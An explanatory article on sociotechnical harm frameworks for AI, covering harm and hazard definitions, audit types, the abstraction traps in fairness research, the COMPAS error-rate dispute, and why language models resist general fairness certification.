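# Sociotechnical harm frameworks for AI: dignity violations, performance disparities and downstream social effects

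## What sociotechnical harm and an AI audit are

Sociotechnical harm is damage that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes in combination with the people, institutions and social hierarchies around it. Researchers in computer science, law and sociology use the concept to explain why software that passes its tests can still hurt people once an organisation uses it, and to decide what an auditor should look for.

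A speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, might mishear speakers with one accent twice as often as speakers with another. Commercial recognisers have such gaps, between races and dialects among others. In a music app, a misheard speaker gets the wrong song and asks again. In a courtroom, the program's text may become the official record of what a witness said, and an appeal judge who never heard the witness works from that record. Representative Harriet Hageman's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026*, would set up a task force to find out, among other things, whether speech recognition alters what people with an accent, a dialect or a speech impediment say in court. The bill reserves one seat for a judge who has had to reverse a ruling because of a deficient record. There are still good reasons to want the technology.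 Britain's Ministry of Justice plans to study its own tool, Justice Transcribe, because transcripts now cost some victims of crime thousands of pounds, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts* (2026).

In this example, the *model* is the trained mathematical function that turns sound into words. The *AI system* is the model plus everything else that makes it a working product, such as the audio feed, the data and the screen on which the text appears. The *sociotechnical system* also includes the people, organisations, rules and habits that shape the product's effects. For courts, *The State of Commercial Automatic French Legal Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) lists the court reporter, who must certify that the transcript is correct; the copyist, who often prepares a first draft; the legal system, which employs the reporter; and the litigant. A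 reporter may catch the recogniser's mistakes by checking every line against the recording, but may miss them with forty transcripts due on Friday. The wider system can therefore prevent a poor model from causing harm or make a decent model dangerous.

### Where the word comes from

The term "sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining. In 1949 the mines were mechanising, but their productivity was not keeping pace, and the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London had researchers studying the industry. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that one of them, a former miner named Ken Bamforth, revisited a colliery in South Yorkshire and reported on a seam where small groups of men swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Absenteeism there was low and productivity was high. Across the industry, absenteeism averaged 20 percent,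 and mechanised "longwall" working had split the job into single tasks under coercive supervision.

*Socio-Technical Approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, traces the practice of treating a production unit as a socio-technical system to a 1951 study by Eric Trist and Bamforth. The study's lesson was that machinery does not dictate how people must organise their work, and that results depend on how well the two fit together. The comparison was not a clean experiment, because the technology had changed along with the organisation: better roof control had allowed a different method of mining in the new seam. But Trist points out that changing the organisation was still a choice, since the mine could have kept the old one with minor modifications.

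Scholars of AI fairness took the word "sociotechnical" from science and technology studies, which examines how societies make and use technology. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that, in that field, a sociotechnical system is any combination of technical and social components, and no technology works as intended without both. This usage is looser than the original. Trist's colleague Emery wanted to keep the term for organisations whose output depends directly on their equipment, which would probably have excluded courts. Trist wanted to know which arrangements made miners productive and satisfied, whereas the fairness scholars want to know whom an arrangement hurts, and they give much more weight to power.

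### Harm, hazard and risk

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) defines harm as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation in the world. By this definition, a wrong word in a computer file becomes a harm only when somebody reads it or acts on it and another person suffers as a result.

A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term from safety engineering, where it forms part of a chain. A system has attributes, which are observable properties. A measure puts a number on an attribute, and a criterion sets the acceptable limit. When the attribute passes that limit, there is a hazard, and harm may follow.

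In the courtroom, the attribute would be the accuracy of the transcript for speakers of each accent. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the machine got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. If a witness speaks 1,000 words and the machine makes 100 errors, the rate is 10 percent. Suppose the court's criterion is that no group's rate may exceed 5 percent. A rate of 10 percent for one accent is then a hazard, and the harm occurs when "I did not sign it" enters the record without the "not" and a judge relies on it. This chain has two weaknesses. The word error rate counts a lost "um" the same as a lost "not", and somebody has to choose the 5 percent limit. Rismani and colleagues found that many published measures come without guidance on where to set such a limit.

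The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes harm from hazard in much the same way. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an AI *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI *hazard* as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses and elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so an overworked court reporter could be part of a hazard even where the model is no worse than competing models.

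*Risk* combines the probability of a bad event with the severity of its consequences. If the recogniser garbles one sentence in fifty both in the music app and in court, the probability of an error is the same, but the severity and the chance that someone corrects the error in time differ. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that nobody can estimate the probability of harm for certain AI technologies, and that what regulators call risks are in those cases deep uncertainties. This objection is weak for a speech recogniser, because anyone with a recording can count its errors, but considerably stronger for slow effects on a whole society.

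### The kinds of harm

A *dignity violation* is treatment or portrayal that denies people equal standing or respect, as when a photo app labels a non-binary user "man" or "woman". A *quality-of-service harm* is worse service for some groups than for others, as when a voice assistant makes speakers with one accent repeat every request. The *performance disparity* is the measured gap between the groups, which is evidence of the harm rather than the harm itself. A *downstream social effect*, or social system harm, is a large-scale harm that often appears late. For example, if courts misrecorded one community's testimony for years, its members might stop coming forward as witnesses.

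Auditors usually consider unfair allocation alongside dignity violations, performance disparities and downstream social effects. An *allocative harm* occurs when a system unfairly withholds resources, opportunities or information, for example by screening qualified applicants out of a job. Shelby and colleagues also include harm to relations between people, so their taxonomy has five categories.

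A single error can cause more than one of these harms, as an experiment on subtitles suggests. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) took one-minute clips of talks by four men of South Asian appearance and used a voice generator to give each man both an American and an Indian accent. They then showed 207 people in the United States two clips each, one with accurate subtitles and one with faulty subtitles produced by a commercial service. Viewers could hear the men clearly, but the faulty subtitles still lowered the speaker's average rating on a five-point scale, from 3.98 to 3.48 for the Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 for the American one.

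The researchers had expected viewers to judge the Indian accent more harshly, but they found no sign of this. When subtitle quality was equal, speakers with either accent lost about the same amount of standing. It is reasonable to infer that if a recogniser makes more errors for one accent, real speakers with that accent will lose more standing. A word error rate would measure the disparity in the model's errors, but not the resulting loss of standing with the audience.

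### False positives, false negatives and comparison between groups

Many AI systems sort people into two groups, and they can make two kinds of error. For a tool that predicts which defendants will miss their next court hearing, a *false positive* is a defendant the tool flags who would have appeared. A *false negative* is a defendant the tool does not flag who then fails to appear. The false positive rate is the share flagged among all defendants who would have appeared, and the false negative rate is the share not flagged among all those who would not have appeared.

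Comparing groups means calculating these rates separately for each group. Here are invented figures for two groups of 100 defendants. In each group, 80 would appear in court and 20 would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, out of 80 who would appear | 16 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| False negatives, out of 20 who would not appear | 4 | 12 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 60% |
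| Correct predictions, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct flags, out of all flags | 16 of 32 | 8 of 16 |

The tool classifies 80 people correctly in each group, and half of its flags are correct in each group. Its developer could truthfully call it equally accurate for both. Yet a reliable defendant in group A is twice as likely to be flagged as a reliable defendant in group B. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because fewer false negatives in group A offset the extra false positives.

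Whether the gap matters, and which gap matters most, depends on the consequences of an error. Selbst and colleagues contrast hiring with criminal justice. When software screens job applications, a false negative can end a good candidate's chances, while a false positive makes a little extra work for the employer. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone locked up. The calculation is the same in both settings and doesn't show which error is worse.

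### Who carries out an audit

An *audit* is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria. The developer, a hired auditor, or outsiders such as journalists, academics and campaign groups may carry it out. Outsiders often have no more access than an ordinary customer. For example, the developer's staff might test the court recogniser on their library of recordings. A consultancy under contract might test it using its internal logs. A newspaper might buy a subscription, test the recogniser on recordings of different accents and count the errors.

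Authors use different terms for these arrangements, so readers of audit reports have to check what each one means. A firm that the developer pays is an "external" auditor in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a "second-party" auditor in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), and an "internal" auditor in *AI auditing* (2024), which applies that term to any auditor under contract with the target. Some authors don't call work done without any access an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves its own proposed audits for parties with formal access. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that work by journalists, academics and non-profit organisations is not conventionally counted as auditing, but acknowledges that it has been critical in exposing weaknesses in AI systems, which is a good reason to prefer the broader definition.

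The dispute over names reflects a trade-off between independence and access. Developers can see everything inside their own product, but the public does not regard their audits as independent, partly because, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) observes, they rarely share the results. Being paid raises similar doubts about hired auditors. Outsiders don't have this conflict of interest, but they have less information. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) therefore treats access separately from the auditor's identity, and uses the term *black box audit* for an independent examination by someone who can see only what a customer sees. A certification body, for instance, may be independent and still have authority to inspect internal documents.

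However, the developer's engineers can inspect every parameter of the recogniser without learning whether reporters correct its transcripts or whether judges trust them. A court could let an auditor with no technical access observe both in the courtroom.

### A modest claim and a strong one

Sociotechnical scholars agree that testing a model cannot settle whether a system is harmful. They make two versions of this claim, and one needs more support than the other.

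The modest version of the claim is that model tests are not enough. Rismani and colleagues argue that evaluating one component does not assess a property of the whole system, because harm can come from how the parts interact even when each works as intended. They also show that research practice has been far from acting on this. Of 791 measures drawn from 257 computing papers, 57.3 percent assessed the model, 42.6 percent its output, and 25.4 percent the interaction between users and output (some measures count in more than one category). Of the fairness measures, 87.5 percent assessed the model or the output. The papers date mostly from 2017 to 2023, and the figures describe what researchers proposed, not what companies do in private. The shortage of wider measures also does not prove that the narrow ones are misleading.

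On the strong view, fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and not of models. Selbst and colleagues argue for this view, and call it an "abstraction error" to describe a tool as fair apart from its setting. They say this error leads designers into five characteristic traps. On the modest view, a model test is partial evidence about fairness, but on the strong view it is evidence about something else, such as error rates, which bear on fairness only once someone has described the institution that uses the model. The strong view still allows measurement. Selbst and colleagues accept that no analysis can cover the whole of society, and recommend that designers include at least one social element, such as an institution or a human decision, in what they analyse.

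The strong form is partly a thesis about the meaning of a word, so no experiment will refute it outright, but evidence can make it more or less useful. If a gap in a model's error rates reliably predicted a gap in what happened to people wherever the model was used, "unfair model" would be a harmless shorthand and auditors would need only the modest form. The subtitle experiment gives this a little support, since viewers penalised errors about equally whoever was speaking. The strong form would be more useful if the same model, with the same error rates, led to fair treatment in one court and unfair treatment in another.

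## Why the model alone cannot settle whether a system is fair

Programmers manage complexity through abstraction, which means treating parts of a system as black boxes. Someone who uses a sorting routine, for example, needs to know only what goes in and what comes out. Selbst and colleagues, who had worked on fair machine learning themselves, object to only one use of abstraction, in which researchers treat fairness as a property of the box, define it in terms of inputs and outputs, and then issue guarantees.

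Their main example is pretrial risk assessment in the United States. After an arrest, a tool estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court hearing, and sometimes the chance of a new crime. A judge sees the estimate, usually as a recommendation, and then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention.

### Three frames

In the *algorithmic frame*, the system is the model alone. The developer has already chosen which facts represent a defendant and which label the model should predict, such as "missed a hearing". The only thing left to test is how accurately the model predicts that label in new cases, so this frame offers no way to define fairness.

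The *data frame* also includes the inputs and outputs. It lets a researcher ask whether the label is good, compare error rates between racial groups, or repair skewed training data. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame, as did the earlier comparison of two groups of 100 defendants.

The *sociotechnical frame* adds the people and institutions that act on the model's output. A pretrial tool needs this frame because it produces a probability, while people judge whether a court is just by its decisions to release, set bail or detain. If a high score automatically led to detention, the wider frame would add little. The argument therefore depends on scores not fully determining outcomes, and the five traps are ways designers overlook this.

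### The framing trap

The *framing trap* is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Suppose the vendor of a risk assessment tool for judges guarantees that, at certain cut-offs between low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. That guarantee depends on judges following the tool. Some judges defer to it too readily, some ignore it, and some depart from it in biased ways. A judge who follows only some of the recommendations in effect moves the cut-off, which weakens the guarantee. If the judge departs from them more often for one group than for another, the guarantee may not hold at all.

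In an invented example, a tool wrongly flags 20 of every 100 harmless defendants in each of two groups, A and B. Judges release everyone the tool does not flag. They also release half of the flagged defendants in group A, but only a quarter of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged by the tool | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged, but released by a judge | 10 | 5 |
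| Wrongly detained | 10 | 15 |

An auditor who tested only the tool would find a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, and so no disparity, even though a harmless defendant in group B is one and a half times as likely to go to jail. The developer could correct this by making the tool's error rates unequal. If the tool wrongly flagged only about 13 harmless defendants in group B, judges with the same habits would detain about 10 in each group, but the tool would fail an audit of its error rates. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) similarly showed that algorithms that are each fair in isolation can form an unfair system, and that a fair system can include components that seem unfair.

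The release rates in the example are arbitrary, but *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) gives a reason to expect such effects. In its mathematical model, a decision-maker starts with a belief about two groups and revises it after seeing the tool's prediction. A common way to make a tool fairer is to withhold group membership from it. This reduces disparity when the prediction is the decision, but with a prejudiced decision-maker it may not reduce disparity and can even increase it. For example, a judge might believe that one group's risk is 20 points higher than the other's when the true gap is 5. A score that averages over both groups may correct the judge's estimate of overall risk, but it contains no information about the gap, so the judge still believes the gap is 20 points. Separate averages for each group would move that belief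 towards 5.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people estimated test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education, with the average score of similar test-takers as an aid. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower, although women had in fact done better. When it was specific to each gender, the gap in ratings was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These are preliminary results from a low-stakes task, and the researchers suspect that participants misunderstood how education relates to maths ability in each gender, rather than marking down women with the same profile as men. Still, the experiment supports the central point of the framing argument, because the effect of a gender-blind tool on fairness depended on what its users already believed.

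Selbst and colleagues propose "heterogeneous engineering" as a remedy, the sociologist John Law's term for designing the human and technical parts of a system together. They compare a designer who ignores the human parts to a company that builds a mobile phone without knowing about data plans, satellites or regulators. The designer of a pretrial tool would study how judges in the court using it respond to scores, include the judges' behaviour in testing, and apply the fairness criterion to the decision to detain rather than to the score.

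### The portability trap

Programmers prize code that works anywhere, and machine learning makes this easy. To a programmer, predicting who will default on a loan, who will be a bad employee and who will reoffend are all "binary classification" problems, and the same code can handle all three. Fairness researchers also value methods that work anywhere. One well-regarded paper describes a "fair wrapper" that a developer can put around any classifier.

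The *portability trap* is the failure to see that a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Every fairness method makes assumptions about its setting, such as that the recorded data closely reflect the facts that matter. A firm's sales figures may closely match its employees' actual sales, but a county's arrest records are a poor guide to who committed crimes. Local concerns can differ even between two courts. Statistical techniques for adapting a model to a new place treat the place as a change in the distribution of the data, so they can account for a county with older defendants but not for one where defence lawyers never see the score.

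Selbst and colleagues take a remedy from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators, designed by French engineers, that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how they metered and paid for electricity. Akrich called such built-in assumptions about use a "script". The developer of a risk tool should write down its script, including the intended uses and limits. A court that buys an off-the-shelf algorithm should assume that it may need changes or may not work there at all, even if it is labeled "fair".

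### The formalism trap and the COMPAS dispute

The *formalism trap* is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of fairness. The standard example is the dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk, and that among those who did, white defendants were about twice as likely as Black defendants to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe replied that the high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races because about the same share of Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

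Both sides had described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this was possible with an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. *FPR* and *FNR* are the false positive and false negative rates for predicting reoffending.

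The identity follows from counting. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1−FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the tool flags wrongly, and dividing that by 1−p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the groups' base rates are 50 and 30 percent.

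| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of all flags) | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

The gap between 40 and 17 percent comes entirely from the difference in base rates. The developer could close it by holding both error rates at 40 percent in both groups. But the tool would flag 180 reoffenders and 280 other people in the second group, so only 39 percent of its flags there would be correct, compared with 60 percent in the first. Apart from trivial cases, such as a tool that flags nobody, a tool can have equal error rates and equally accurate flags in both groups only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

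Among the 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in Chouldechova's data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The gap in error rates remained large at a cut-off of 7 on the ten-point scale, although some critics had blamed it on ProPublica's cut-off of 4. Recorded reoffending rates need careful interpretation, because a group that the police watch more closely will have a higher recorded rate even if its members behave no differently.

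The identity shows which combinations of criteria are impossible, but not which of the possible ones is best. Equal PPV matters to a judge who wants a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, while equal false positive rates matter to defendants who would have done no harm and want the same chance of not being flagged. Choosing between the two criteria requires deciding whose complaint is more serious.

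Specialists who accept the mathematics still disagree about this. The book chapter *Fairness* favours calibration because it treats like cases alike. Calibration is related to equal PPV and requires a given score to have the same evidential value in every group. The chapter allows that other demands of justice may outweigh fairness in this sense. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that he and his textbook co-authors regard equal error rates as meaningful, but would use any such metric only as a diagnostic, never as a constraint that a system must satisfy.

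### Procedure, context and contestability

Selbst and colleagues make a further claim, that perhaps no formula is a valid description of fairness. They give three reasons.

Fairness depends partly on procedure. American law forbids an employer to dismiss someone because of race but usually allows the employer to dismiss the same person for another reason. The outcome is identical, so a measure of outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers have also turned the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80 percent guideline into a formula. If 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women pass a hiring test, the ratio is 76 percent, below the guideline. Legally, a low ratio only begins the inquiry. The employer may show that the test is job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicant may then show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory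 alternative.

A formula that measures only outcomes can also miss the main harm. Narayanan describes how the Dutch authorities used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, in a scandal that led the cabinet to resign in 2021. He writes that such systems have often relied on flawed data and left the accused no opportunity to appeal. Equal error rates across groups would not have provided that opportunity. Procedural fairness can still be measured, however. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), a study with people involved in the lending platform Kiva, divides fairness into outcomes, processes and interpersonal treatment, and proposes indicators for each.

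Fairness also depends on context. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that only the cultural setting can show which distinctions between people are wrongful. In Chouldechova's example from criminal justice, some risk scores, including one that U.S. federal courts use for people under supervision after a conviction, are meant to direct help to those at high risk. If a false positive leads to unnecessary help instead of detention, a group's higher false positive rate is a different kind of problem and may not burden that group at all. The same error rates can therefore be unjust in one institution and tolerable in another, which favours the strong version of the sociotechnical claim.

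Fairness is contestable. Legislators, courts and campaigners keep changing what counts as discrimination, and a designer who writes one definition into code takes a side, often without any public process. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, calls fairness, justice and equality "essentially contested concepts" because people who agree on them in the abstract still disagree on how to put them into practice.

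Selbst and colleagues do not reject mathematical definitions of fairness, but they recommend asking whose problem each one solves. They also warn against what sociologists of technology call rhetorical closure, in which influential people declare a problem solved and move on. For a pretrial tool, they suggest pairing an interpretable model with a formal procedure that lets a defence lawyer challenge the score before the judge, either because the data are wrong or because the client's circumstances are unusual.

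### The ripple effect trap

A new tool also changes the institution that adopts it, and designers who ignore this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. A judge who used to form a view after hearing a probation officer's recommendation now sees a risk score first. Some judges may defer to the score because it looks rigorous, and others may resent a private company's influence on their work. Their habits may also change as the scores become familiar. The release rates of one half and one quarter in the invented example are therefore not fixed. If a developer adjusted the tool to offset them, judges might notice and change their decisions in response.

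Using a score can also shift the values behind a decision. At sentencing, a dangerousness score puts a number on one purpose of punishment, keeping dangerous people off the streets, while rehabilitation and deterrence have no number and may get less weight. Defendants may also adapt their answers to get a better score. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that asked, for example, how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, and the safer answer is easy to guess. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point out in *Making a Murderer* that if a harsher sentence itself makes someone more likely to reoffend, a check against past records may miss the harm.

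Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies, which can show before full deployment whether judges follow the scores. They also recommend "what if" exercises, because a newly elected local government could use a tool to detain more people even though reformers introduced it to release more.

### The solutionism trap

The *solutionism trap* is the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. A team that starts with a tool and gradually considers more of its context never asks whether to build it. According to Selbst and colleagues, no amount of modelling will help when the meaning of fairness is politically unsettled, or when the system is too complex to model or depends on things that nobody can measure.

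A team that predicts which defendants will miss court can overlook why they miss it. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) observe in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that many have no transport or are confused about the time and place. A bus ticket or a text message addresses the cause, whereas a more accurate prediction only identifies who will be absent. Good predictions may therefore not lead to good decisions, which is the first recurring shortcoming that Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list in their critique of decision-making by prediction.

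Designers should therefore consider the traps in reverse order, beginning with whether a tool is appropriate. For pretrial detention, they should compare the tool with other algorithms, with what judges already do, and with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with non-violent offences by default. If the tool is still the best option, or the law requires one, the other four traps serve as a checklist for building it.

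### Where does the system end?

A sociotechnical system has no natural boundary. For example, judges may answer to voters, the police decide whom to arrest, and poverty affects who can get to court. If fairness is a property of the whole system, it may seem impossible to assess.

Selbst and colleagues' rule of including at least one social element keeps the task manageable, and they also want any guarantee to specify which parts of the system it covers. In the invented example, including one social element was enough to change the verdict, but the rule leaves open which element to include. Selbst and colleagues also warn that when information is scarce, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better, and this applies to guesses about how judges behave. An honest statement about the tool alone may be better than a guarantee based on such a guess.

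Safety engineering offers a more systematic way to choose what to examine. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) propose a method for finding the points in a decision process where people, software and AI may together produce an unfair outcome, and deriving requirements to prevent it. They tried it in several organisations. The method still covers only the chosen process, so an analysis of how a court handles its cases would leave out the police who bring them.

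### Are human decisions any better?

Another objection is that human decisions may be worse. Narayanan quotes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that simulated replacing judges' predictions with an algorithm's. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime, and racial disparities could fall at the same time. If judges' decisions can be improved this much, holding every tool responsible for the whole system could protect a bad status quo.

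This is a serious point, and it is why the checklist includes a comparison with existing human practice. A tool can be an improvement without being perfect. But the figures come from a policy simulation, not from judges using a tool. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in different regions responded differently. The relevant comparison is between a court with the tool and the same court without it.

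It also matters how dangerous someone must be before detention is justified. Narayanan cites work by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to warrant it. If they are right, judges and algorithms both detain too many people, and an algorithm could outperform judges without making detention just.

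### What formal methods can do

Abebe and colleagues accept much of the criticism of technical fairness research but argue that computing can still support social change, and they describe four roles for it.

Computing can serve as a *diagnostic* by measuring a problem. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial facial analysis systems performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin, after which Microsoft and IBM reported improvements. As a *formalizer*, computing requires institutions to define their goals explicitly. The legal question at a bail hearing is whether a defendant is likely to flee or violently harm someone, but many tools predict any missed appointment, which exaggerates the danger. That mismatch is easier to challenge when a developer has written down the target than when a judge leaves it unstated. As a *rebuttal*, computing shows what technology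 cannot do. A group of experts told the U.S. immigration authorities that no computational method could reliably assess whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society", and the authorities later abandoned the plan. Computing can also serve as a *synecdoche*, a part that stands for the whole, when the software used to manage an old problem such as poverty draws attention to the problem itself.

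These uses suggest that formal work is still valuable even if we accept the warning about the formalism trap. Chouldechova's identity is formal work, and it is the best evidence that the COMPAS dispute was about values. A related result, which Abebe and colleagues also discuss, applies to any method of assigning risk estimates to groups with different base rates, including human judgement, so replacing the algorithm with a judge would not remove the conflict. The paper on the formalism trap is largely compatible with the one by Abebe and colleagues, since it warns against using a formula to certify a system as fair, while theirs recommends using formulas to find out what is wrong with the system.

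These uses are hard to keep separate in practice, as Abebe and colleagues acknowledge. Some employers treat the 80 percent guideline, which began as a diagnostic, as a target. Criticism of a tool's inaccuracy can also lead to a more accurate tool when the critics wanted no tool at all. For example, making facial recognition equally accurate across races does not stop the police from using it.

### Can a model itself be unjust?

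Lazar and Stone reject the strong version of this claim. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), they argue that a predictive model can be unjust apart from the decisions people make with it. On their principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They consider it circular to judge models solely by outcomes, because a court wants to use the prediction to justify a detention, but an auditor would have to assume the detention to evaluate the prediction. They also fear that engineers who tune models to produce the society they favour will bypass democratic decisions.

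Lazar and Stone's argument shows that it can make sense to call a model unjust. But their principle applies only once someone has established which groups are disadvantaged and why the model serves them worse. They also say that the reason matters. When exam-monitoring software works worse on darker skin, partly because camera makers treat lighter skin as normal, the gap is more serious than one caused by an innocent statistical artefact. An engineer cannot learn the cause of a gap from the error rates, so the main practical lesson of the sociotechnical argument holds even if fairness is sometimes a property of models.

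Narayanan argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He wants researchers to study the "algorithmic bureaucracy", which is the organisation, its staff and its software together. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he says, readers could still object to jailing people for crimes they had not committed, or to a score that defendants could not challenge.

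The thought experiment is a good argument against the idea that equal error rates are sufficient for justice, but it does not show that unequal error rates are unimportant. Narayanan lists cases in which a discriminatory algorithm was, to varying degrees, the problem and the response was adequate, though he regards them as a small minority. Amazon, for example, scrapped a CV-screening tool that had a gender bias.

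### Models built to be portable

A general-purpose language model is designed for use in many settings. The same model may screen CVs and write bedtime stories, so the portability trap seems inherent in its design. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that nobody can make such a model fair in general by the standards researchers developed for narrow tools.

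The model alone cannot settle whether a system is fair, partly because measures such as equal error rates need a target population, for instance the defendants of one county, and a model trained on a vast body of text and used everywhere does not have one. Different uses can also have conflicting requirements. A bank may want a model to ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need it to take pregnancy into account, so removing the information for one use damages the other. Testing every combination of five personal attributes with three values each would take 243 tests for one use and 4,860 for 20 uses. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), most existing measures handle a single attribute with two values.

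"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, which Anthis and colleagues did not derive mathematically. They allow that new frameworks might get around the obstacles, and they leave open how far a model could go toward satisfying the measures in real settings. Their argument is more convincing against a general certificate of fairness than against useful tests for particular uses.

Experiments support testing a model for bias in the specific task it will be used for. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three common kinds of bias test with three realistic tasks on seven models. One of the common tests gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to have various occupations, descriptions of imaginary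 users of a product, and exercises for learners of English. The model that appeared least biased on the common tests was the least biased in the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so a test based on bedtime stories would not be an adequate test of bias in English lessons.

The study covered one kind of bias in a few older models, and it measured text rather than effects on readers. Even so, it is direct evidence against using one bias score to summarise a model's behaviour in every setting.

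Research on hiring gives a more mixed picture. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions against bias, which had worked in earlier controlled tests, failed once the prompt contained realistic details. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between racial or gender groups. This supports the sociotechnical side, but their remedy was internal to the model. Neutralising patterns in its activity that correlate with race and gender reduced the bias in every scenario they tested.

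Some biases also appear across countries. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured female candidates when they assessed Japanese CVs for Japanese companies, as earlier studies had found in Western settings. The bias persisted when the researchers told the models to disregard names and gender. Tests of a model can therefore be useful as warnings, since a bias found in one country can give auditors good reason to expect it in another, even if nobody can certify the model as fair everywhere. Whether that bias changes who gets a job still depends on what recruiters do with the ratings.

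There is a similar debate about the safety of these models. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas safety work on advanced AI models typically looks for dangers that do not depend on the application. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety questions mostly have no answer until someone specifies the context. A phishing email, for example, may look like any other email, and the model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link. They make exceptions for some outputs, such as sexual images of children, that are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the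 system or its setting, and that blanket statements do not help to decide which. The hiring studies support dividing safeguards for fairness in a similar way.

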